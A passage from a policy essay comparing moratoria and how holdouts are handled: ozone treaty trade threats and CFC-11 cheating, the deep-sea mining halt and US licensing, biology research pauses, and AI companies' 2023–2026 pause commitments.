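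A threat to stop trading must also be believable, since carrying it out hurts the country that made it. With nine members and one outsider, each member loses $1 million and the outsider loses $9 million, so the threat costs each member little to carry out when membership is large. Barrett added that leakage makes the threat more believable. If CFC production would otherwise move to the outsider, members protect both the ozone layer and their own industries by refusing to trade with it. A threat to resume the harmful activity lacks this advantage.

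Real countries are not identical, so the pressure on a holdout depends on how much of its trade the members control. Three large economies can matter more than fifty small ones.

### Paying developing countries to join

China and India used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. They had little reason to accept limits to address a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries also got about ten more years to phase out the main CFCs.

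In the ten-country example, paying half the $4 million cost of joining lowers the tipping point from seven other members to six, and paying all of it lowers the tipping point to five. Money and trade threats therefore reinforce each other, because using more of one reduces how much of the other is needed.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, and India and South Korea joined in 1992. South Korea had expanded its own CFC production, and Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) attributed its decision to join partly to fear of losing export markets. In September 2009 the protocol became the first environmental treaty of its kind that every UN member had ratified. By then its Multilateral Fund had committed more than $2 billion.

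Because almost every country joined, members rarely had to use the trade ban. That makes its effect hard to measure, since the record would look the same whether the threat of a ban persuaded countries to join or they would have joined without it.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Even after every country had joined, some could still cheat. CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, leaks slowly out of old buildings and refrigerators and breaks down in the atmosphere over decades. With no new production, its concentration should have kept falling at a steady or increasing rate.

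*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which pointed to a source in the north. Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

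Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. Stations on islands in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from the mainland, and the researchers used weather models to work out where that air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase.

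Faster leakage from old foam could not plausibly explain such a sudden rise, so someone was probably making new CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by asking Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China's government stepped up inspections, and the emissions fell quickly. Two 2021 papers, one led by Montzka and the other by Sunyoung Park, reported that worldwide emissions had dropped by about a quarter, to some 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Eastern China's had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise.

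This is about as good a result as monitoring without consent has produced. Researchers could measure air in South Korea without China's permission, and the evidence was specific enough to identify provinces. But about six years passed between the first extra emissions and publication, and part of the increase was never traced because few stations stand downwind of other industrial regions. Article 4's trade ban didn't help, because it applied only to non-parties and China was a party. Publicity seems to have been what worked, and it was aimed at a government that had no strong wish to protect the illegal factories.

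### Whether cheap substitutes did the work

Sceptics can fairly say that the ozone treaty succeeded because giving up CFCs turned out to be easy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated, in figures Barrett reproduced, that the phase-out would cost the United States $21 billion over the long term. The benefit, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be nearly $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone, and about $3.6 trillion if others joined. A country facing those figures needed no threat to persuade it. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and substitutes soon proved cheaper than most people had expected.

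This explains the behaviour of the United States and other rich countries well, but not why poorer countries joined, since they had less to gain, more urgent uses for their money and, in some cases, new CFC factories. The substitutes were also partly a product of the treaty. Du Pont had cut back its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it when regulation became likely again. The illegal foam makers in China went back to CFC-11 long after substitutes were on sale, so even a small price difference could tempt a company that expected to get away with it.

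On balance, substitutes made the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals affordable, and money and trade pressure together made it nearly universal. The effects of the money and the trade pressure can't be cleanly separated, because the fund and the trade ban took effect within about a year of each other. Driftnets had worse substitutes, at least for squid, but three governments still ended a $785 million fishery. The driftnet case is therefore better evidence that market threats work, although the fleets were already in decline.

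Both regimes had three advantages that a future moratorium might lack. First, their members controlled markets that the holdouts needed. Rich countries used most of the world's CFCs and bought many of the goods that contained them, and the United States was a large buyer of fish. Second, fishing crews and factories had other ways to make money. Third, outsiders could detect evasion from nets in the ocean or gases in the air. If members control only a small part of the market, a ban may just split trade into two blocs, as the upper rows of the payoff table suggest. Export controls on AI chips depend on the same kind of market power, and so would the plan in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* to ban plastic imports from countries outside a plastics treaty.

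## Deep-sea mining: a halt challenged by a major power outside the treaty

The United States, which made the threats in the disputes over whaling and driftnets, is itself outside the treaty that covers deep-sea mining. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, because the organisation that governs it has not finished writing the rules. But since April 2025 the US government has been working to license mining there under its own law.

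Deep-sea mining mainly targets polymetallic nodules, potato-sized rocks that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on the seabed or half buried in it, mostly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Opponents fear that mining would destroy ecosystems before scientists have studied them, and that the ecosystems might never recover.

### A halt by default

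The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982 and took effect in 1994, makes the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction ("the Area") and its minerals the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any part of the Area, and members must share the benefits of mining fairly.

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls access to these minerals. Every party to the convention is automatically a member, and the Authority has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). A company that wants to work in the Area needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. An exploration contract lets the company survey the seabed and test equipment. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations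 Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

Commercial mining requires a separate exploitation contract. The Authority has never issued one, because its members are still negotiating the regulations, known as the Mining Code. The Council, its 36-member executive body, can adopt the code only by consensus, so a single member can hold it up. Seabed mining therefore stays halted while governments disagree, whereas governments that wanted to halt whaling had to win three-quarters of the votes in the whaling commission.

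The halt has already affected companies' behaviour. In July 2026 Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the Authority's expert commission, reported that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned. The contractors blamed the lack of mining rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

Some states want a deliberate halt, which they call a moratorium or a precautionary pause. The present halt could end as soon as the Council adopts the code, but a precautionary pause would last until scientists understood the likely damage. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported such a pause, more than a quarter of the Authority's members. Terra Daily, citing an alliance of campaign groups, reported that the number had risen from 12 in 2022 to 37 in July 2025.

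Some of the 46 could mine if they chose to. Germany's geological institute, for instance, holds exploration contracts. But China, Japan and Russia, which also have contractors, want the Authority to finish the code. Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors a mining company, argues that a moratorium has no basis in the convention and that precaution does not justify an indefinite ban.

### Nauru starts the clock

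Nauru had already tried to force the Authority to act. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the convention's seabed rules to meet objections from rich countries, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the convention and any draft rules that exist. Governments disagree about whether this wording obliges the Council to approve the plan.

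In June 2021 Nauru invoked the provision on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023. The threat was serious because the voting rules favour applicants. Once the expert commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers, which are groups of states with similar interests. A minority of the Council could therefore have let mining begin.

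The deadline passed without a code. The Council had declared in March 2023 that commercial mining should not go ahead without regulations, and that July it set a new target of 2025. It did not settle how it would handle an application that arrived earlier, and the question went untested because The Metals Company held its application back.

The Council also missed the new target. It finished a line-by-line reading of the 107 draft regulations in July 2025, but members were still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*). According to a letter quoted by Terra Daily that month, the Council was not bound, "legally or politically", to adopt the code by the end of the year. After another round of talks in July 2026, members scheduled further sessions for March and July 2027. Nauru, which the Authority now calls Naoero, complained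 that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one".

Under the two-year provision, missing the deadline had no consequence unless a company then applied for approval. Applying would have been risky for The Metals Company, since a provisional approval without agreed rules would have been easy to challenge and hard to finance. Nauru's move probably sped up the drafting. It may also have hardened the opposition, since the first group of states calling for a pause formed in 2022, during the two-year period.

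### The American route

The United States never ratified the convention. In 1980, while negotiators were still working on it, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act as a temporary arrangement until the country joined a treaty it could accept. The act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, but it had never issued a permit to mine.

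In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session in Jamaica, delegates learned that The Metals Company planned to apply under this act through its American subsidiary. On 24 April President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14285. The order directed federal agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes. Five days later the subsidiary applied for a permit to mine 25,160 km² of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone and for two exploration licences covering 199,895 km².

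In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for a licence and a permit together, instead of obtaining the licence first. The Metals Company filed a combined application and enlarged its proposed mining area. Other companies also applied. In June Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced that NOAA had found its Pacific exploration application in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

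American officials told the Authority in July that they had approved nothing and had only announced that they had received complete applications. NOAA then certified The Metals Company's application to explore. On 30 September two conservation groups sued over that decision, complaining that NOAA had kept the application's supporting studies from the public. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), published by one of the plaintiffs, describes the certification as the first under the act since Trump took office.

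On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the licence and the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13% that morning. Investors evidently think an American permit would be valuable regardless of what the Authority's members say about it.

The first American seabed leases, announced later that month, are in US federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. One company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (about 127,000 km²), or 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Even if every country joined the convention, a halt in the Area would not stop governments from opening their own waters to mining.

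### Whether the convention binds a country that never joined

The United States argues that the convention's seabed rules do not bind it because it is not a party. In its view, those rules are a contract among the members, whereas the freedom of the high seas is customary law that predates the convention and still applies to everyone. On this reading, an American company may collect nodules much as it may catch fish, as long as it respects other countries' freedom to do the same. The 1980 act claims no sovereignty over the seabed.

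The Authority's members reply that nobody may take what belongs to humankind as a whole. France told the July 2026 Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, that any activity outside the Authority's framework violates international law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, had said the same about unilateral mining when The Metals Company announced its plan.

The convention reserves some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, which is not yet fully operating. There is also a practical grievance that the applications to NOAA overlap with about 80,000 km² of these areas, roughly the size of Austria. The Enterprise's interim head, Eden Charles, warned that the people who established the common heritage principle would be turning in their graves.

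The members' argument applies to the United States only if the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law. Near-universal membership and three decades without mining support the view that it has. But the United States has kept its own mining law since before the convention existed, and a state that has objected to a custom from the start can usually claim exemption from it.

In 2026 Carvalho proposed asking an international tribunal for an advisory opinion. The first of her three draft questions was whether the ban had become customary law, which suggests that the Authority's own lawyers thought the point was open to dispute. China and Russia backed the request. Many other members thought the questions needed more work, and the Assembly put off the decision until 2027. Their caution was reasonable, because an unfavourable or narrow opinion would have strengthened the American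 position.

### Refusing title, ports and processing

Members can act without winning that argument, because the convention clearly binds them. Under Article 137 they may not recognise any claim to part of the Area, or to minerals taken from it outside the Authority's system. As a result, 171 states could treat a cargo of nodules mined under an American permit as having no lawful owner. A buyer in one of those states might not get good title, and a bank might hesitate to lend against the cargo.

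Members have often affirmed this duty but have not yet had to apply it, since no such cargo exists. They also disagree on how far it extends. Carvalho's other two draft questions concerned what members must refuse to recognise, both for claims to the seabed and for the minerals themselves. If each government decides this for itself, the company can look for the most lenient one.

Refusing services would put more direct pressure on a mining company. The Metals Company is Canadian, the ship that lifted its test nodules in 2022 belongs to Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, and a Japanese company has smelted a trial batch. All three countries are members of the Authority, and any of them could forbid its companies to finance, carry or process nodules mined outside the convention. Coastal members could also close their ports to the ships. Governments in an AI pause might have fewer ways to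 put pressure on a developer outside it, apart from restricting its supply of chips.

No government appears to have refused the company any of these services so far. At the July 2026 Assembly, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, urged members not to use the proposed advisory opinion as a reason to postpone national measures against their own companies. It suggested that the tribunal might instead consider whether the Authority could blacklist companies. Four private buyers, BMW, Volvo, Google and Samsung SDI, had already promised in 2021 not to use deep-sea metals until scientists better understood the risks.

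The United States evidently takes the possibility seriously. It told the Assembly it was concerned about domestic or international measures that would block companies operating under legitimate national systems. But refusals would probably hurt less over time, because the 1980 act favours American ships and processing plants and the United States is itself a large market. The trade threats that ended large-scale driftnet fishing worked because the fleets needed American customers, whereas here the members would be threatening a company whose own government could buy the metal.

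### Disciplining the company's subsidiaries

Members have responded only by putting pressure on contractors. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts from the Authority: NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to all 21 contractors, asking about anything that could breach those obligations, including their duty to accept the Authority's control of the Area. All reported no problems, and two called the request unlawful.

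At the end of May, the two subsidiaries sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. According to EJIL: Talk!, it was the chamber's first contentious case. NORI wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was due for renewal in July, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*.

On 18 July the chamber issued provisional orders but did not decide who was right. It told the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for the companies to answer them, and it told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract, and France, Germany and several other members insisted that this would not affect the inquiry. The Council then gave its expert commission until July 2027 to supply the companies with the information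 they had requested.

Two years after the inquiry began, the companies may only just have received a proper set of questions. NOAA took less time to bring the parent company's application close to a decision. Fair procedure accounts for some of the delay, and if the Authority had cancelled contracts without a hearing, other contractors would have had a reason to prefer the American route.

Greenpeace argued that the contracts matter a great deal to the parent company. They stop other contractors from claiming the same areas, and NORI's exploration data went into the American application. If Greenpeace is right, losing the contracts would hurt the company, but it would still have the data, and the cancellation would not affect an American permit. The Authority could then offer the area to another miner, leaving two companies with rival claims to the same nodules.

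### Other countries hold back

In the 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan passed seabed mining laws similar to the American one, and the six countries agreed to avoid overlapping claims. All five of the other countries later joined the convention, and none has sided with the United States again. At the July 2026 meetings, members unanimously described the convention as a pillar of international law and reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate. Even governments impatient to mine, such as Japan's, asked for the mining code to be finished sooner rather than for a way around it. Companies also still want the Authority's contracts. Impossible Metals, an American firm, has applied for one with Bahrain as its sponsor.

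Support for a pause has also grown since the American order, with nine more countries joining between July 2025 and July 2026. Six of them, Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, the Republic of the Congo and Romania, had no mining contract of their own, so they gave up little by joining. Still, the growth in support shows that the American challenge has not so far caused other countries to abandon the halt.

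This restraint may come from respect for the convention or from a lack of commercial pressure, and the evidence so far fits both explanations. Nobody has shown that seabed mining is profitable, and as long as NOAA has issued no permit, other countries lose nothing by waiting. If an American company starts selling nodules at a profit, governments with their own contractors will find it harder to wait.

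The damage depends on how much seabed companies mine in total, so a single American mine would not defeat the halt's environmental purpose. The greater risk is that it leads to a weaker mining code. The United States warned the Assembly that excessive delay and broad moratoriums carry "real risks", and some observers at the meeting said slow progress on the code had led to the American challenge. Members who accept that argument may settle for weaker environmental rules to keep companies inside the system. Other members, including Greece and the Republic of the Congo, cautioned against hurrying. The Council's consensus rule lets its cautious members block a weak code, but each further year of talks makes the American route more attractive to companies tired of waiting.

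## Research pauses in biology: when the outsiders are laboratories

Scientists and the agencies that fund them have called most of the halts to biological research, usually without a treaty, so the outsiders have mostly been laboratories rather than states. Research can move or continue unnoticed much more easily than seabed mining, which requires a large ship, a port and a government willing to license it. A biology experiment may need only a few trained people, a modest grant and equipment that many universities already own. A single outsider also matters more in biology, because a pause on dangerous pathogens is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

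### Asilomar

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that this "recombinant DNA" could turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks.

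The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 people attended, mostly American scientists (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). They concluded, over some outspoken objections, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. These set a level of laboratory security for each type of experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing.

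The NIH relaxed its guidelines as evidence accumulated that the danger was small. Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that twenty years later most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them.

Many scientists had protested against the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to Berg and Maxine Singer and to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg and Singer helped organise the conference, so they are not neutral witnesses. Still, compliance was fairly easy to get. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and its inventors, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter. The halt covered only some experiments, and the conference was seven months away. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold money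 from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Scientists also had reason to hope that restraint would prevent legislation, and Congress never passed any.

Boyer's and Cohen's universities had already applied for a patent on the technique, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million. One of the organisers knew about the application but kept quiet, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of Cobb's essay. If this had become public, the conference might have looked like a way to get the moratorium lifted for profit. But the patent's owners probably had more to gain then from agreed rules than from breaking the moratorium.

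### The Soviet programme

Three Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their links to their country's biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reports that in about 1972 the Soviet leadership decided to use genetic engineering to create microbes better suited to warfare than natural ones. The Asilomar organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda on the ground that a 1972 convention already banned them. The Soviet Union had signed that convention but violated it until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence.

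The claim that everyone observed the moratorium therefore covers only laboratories whose work others could see. Soviet laboratories may well have done none of the postponed experiments in those seven months, because Soviet genetics was far behind, but nobody outside the country could check. The official records are still classified, and most of what is known comes from scientists who worked in the programme's civilian branch.

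The secrecy also defeated the purpose of the safety rules, which was to protect workers and the public from accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The strain was not genetically engineered, but the accident showed how dangerous a hidden laboratory could be to people nearby.

### Bird flu, 2012

In late 2011 the public learned that two research teams funded by the NIH had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team in Wisconsin. An American advisory board asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

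In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended until January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The two laboratories that had caused the alarm took part, so the pause had few obvious outsiders. But the researchers decided for themselves what it covered and when it would end.

The journals achieved less because they could only delay publication of experiments that were already finished. In March 2012 the advisory board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers had appeared in full by June. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and he applied for one under protest.

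The 2012 pause ended at different times for different laboratories, depending on where they were and who funded them. When the signers ended it, they said that researchers in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, should wait until the US government had settled its rules. Researchers with other funding could start at once if their countries had already set conditions for the work.

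### The American funding pauses

In October 2014, after several accidents at its laboratories, the US government stopped new federal funding for research meant to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such work is called gain-of-function research. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks.

The pause was not mandatory even for all federally funded scientists. HHS, the US health department, said that researchers working under government contracts had to stop, while those with existing grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The government also encouraged all other researchers to pause, however they were funded, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014).

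Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause also halted some work it was not meant to stop. According to KBIA (2014), a Missouri public radio station, the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry complained that the order she received covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one.

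President Donald Trump stopped such funding again in May 2025. His order ended federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it in the United States until the government had a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House released in July, turned the suspension into an open-ended prohibition. It bars federal funding for seven categories of research and covers all disease-causing agents, not just three groups of viruses. Research that might fall into a prohibited category needs approval from an independent review body.

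The table compares how the 2014 pause and the 2026 policy treat different laboratories.

| Source of money | 2014 pause | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contract | Must stop | Prohibited |
| Federal grant | No new money; asked to pause existing work | Prohibited |
| Private money, at an institution that also takes federal money | Asked to pause | Institution must report the work every year and is encouraged to stop it |
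| Private money only | Asked to pause | Encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight |

The review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists state that their work is not dangerous. Under the 2026 penalties, a university could lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. A company with no federal funding risks only its eligibility for future grants and contracts.

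Some scientists think the policy restricts too much research at the laboratories it covers. The government had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down whole categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Its effect depends largely on guidance that agencies have until mid-January 2027 to finish. The paused projects remain suspended until that guidance and the review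 body are in place (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

### Whether the work moved abroad

There is little evidence on whether the funding pauses pushed research to other countries. Laboratories without federal money did not have to tell the NIH what they were doing, and there seems to be no reliable count of projects that relocated. Counting published papers by country would not settle the question, because China and other countries were expanding their virology research anyway.

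The most discussed foreign case is a poor example of leakage, because the work did not move to China in response to the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant began in 2014, months before the pause. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover the planned experiments, but told EcoHealth to stop and report if a virus grew much faster than expected. The case is better evidence of how much can depend on how a funder interprets its own definition.

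Research can also fall outside a funding rule without leaving the country. In 2022 Boston University said it had not needed NIH clearance for a disputed coronavirus experiment because the university had paid for it. Decades earlier, Genentech, a California company with private investors, had benefited from a gap in the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were much stricter on natural human genes than on synthetic ones. Genentech's partners built the insulin gene chemically, and in 1978 they announced that bacteria had made human insulin. That year a Harvard team using natural genes had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to comply with the guidelines.

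The 2014 pause probably caused little research to move elsewhere, because it stopped only 11 projects for its full length and specialised laboratories can't easily relocate. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for whaling, because one badly run project that moved could do more harm than pausing the other ten prevented.

### He Jiankui and the law

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to produce a child who can pass the change on. Opposition to it is broad, but no worldwide treaty forbids it. A 1997 European convention bans it in about 30 countries. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited it, a few of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it.

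In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins from embryos whose genes he had edited. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no clear penalty. A court later found that his team had forged ethics documents, so he was a covert violator rather than an outsider. Several American scientists had heard about the project beforehand, but none made it public.

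In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China had no specific law against implanting edited human embryos at the time, but since March 2021 anyone who does so has faced up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui is now free and continues gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

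### Calls for a longer halt

In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg, from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Each government would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, perhaps two years in advance, discussed its plans with other countries and had broad support at home. Like the naval treaties, the proposal allowed countries to leave openly after giving notice, but it would not have been legally binding.

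Collins strongly backed the idea, but other scientists did not, as BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, thought the call mostly repeated what scientists had been saying for years. She preferred strict regulation and objected that a moratorium would last indefinitely, with no path to responsible use. Her worry is fair for moratoria in general, given what happened with whaling, but Lander's group had proposed both a time limit and a path to responsible use.

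Another objection was that a moratorium would not stop another He Jiankui, who had ignored the existing rules. This is true of a voluntary promise among scientists but less convincing against a promise by governments, because a government that joins can pass a criminal law, as China did on its own.

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year halt to heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes such editing as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The organisations' members develop treatments for existing patients, so they also have a commercial reason to avoid a scandal over edited babies. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the statement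 has no legal force and is meant to guide lawmakers.

According to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the same organisations repeated the call in November 2025 because of news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing acceptable. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that one American startup, Preventive, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. This is better evidence of possible leakage than anything from the virus pauses, although it shows only that a company considered moving.

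Embryo editing has also advanced technically. In June 2026, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported on research with a newer method that may make edited embryos more practical. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is testing its own technology for repairing defective genes and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) still argue that embryo editing lacks a medical need, has not been proven safe and raises unresolved ethical questions. They want at least ten more years without clinical use.

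American law still blocks starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, a clause in the yearly spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. But Congress must renew the clause regularly, and it does not stop companies from editing embryos in a laboratory.

### What grants, journals and reputations can control

A funding agency can stop an experiment before it starts, at home or abroad. American rules mattered to Fouchier in Rotterdam because he had American money. An agency loses this influence when it stops funding a laboratory. The 2025 order may have kept American taxpayers from paying for dangerous work in China, but it also left the NIH with no grants for such work there to withdraw.

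Since 1996, Congress has barred federal funding for research that harms or destroys human embryos. Such research has continued in the United States, where scientists who edit embryos rely on private or university money. The NIH therefore cannot pressure them by threatening to withdraw grants for that work.

Journal rejections and damage to a scientist's reputation mostly come after the work is done. No journal published He Jiankui's experiment, but he announced the births in online videos. His university dismissed him only after the births. Scientists who want jobs, students and invitations have good reason to fear that outcome. A startup founder may care more about investors, some of whom want to fund work that others won't do. Frontier AI companies, which pay for their own research and don't need journals, would be even harder to restrain this way.

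Governments can regulate heritable editing without relying on grants. Someone has to transfer the embryo, usually in a fertility clinic, and a government can license the clinic and prosecute its doctors. Virus research has no such final step. The closest equivalents are high-security laboratories and suppliers of synthetic DNA, but a funding agency has no authority over the privately financed ones.

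The NIH still relies mainly on the method it adopted in 1976, which is to make safety rules a condition of funding. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a broader safety policy for all biological hazards, which would also apply as a condition of funding. The government acknowledged in the first footnote of its July policy that binding every American laboratory would take an act of Congress. So far it has only asked a working group to explore the options.

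## The AI slowdown of 2026: voluntary restraint among competing companies

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit with no control over AI companies' funding, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the best model at the time, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI a few months later. No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that the call had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

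### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy under which it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. The policy bound no other company, and a 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without similar protections. This was in effect a matching clause, and Anthropic would decide for itself when it applied, much as the naval powers did in the 1930s.

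In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was serious.

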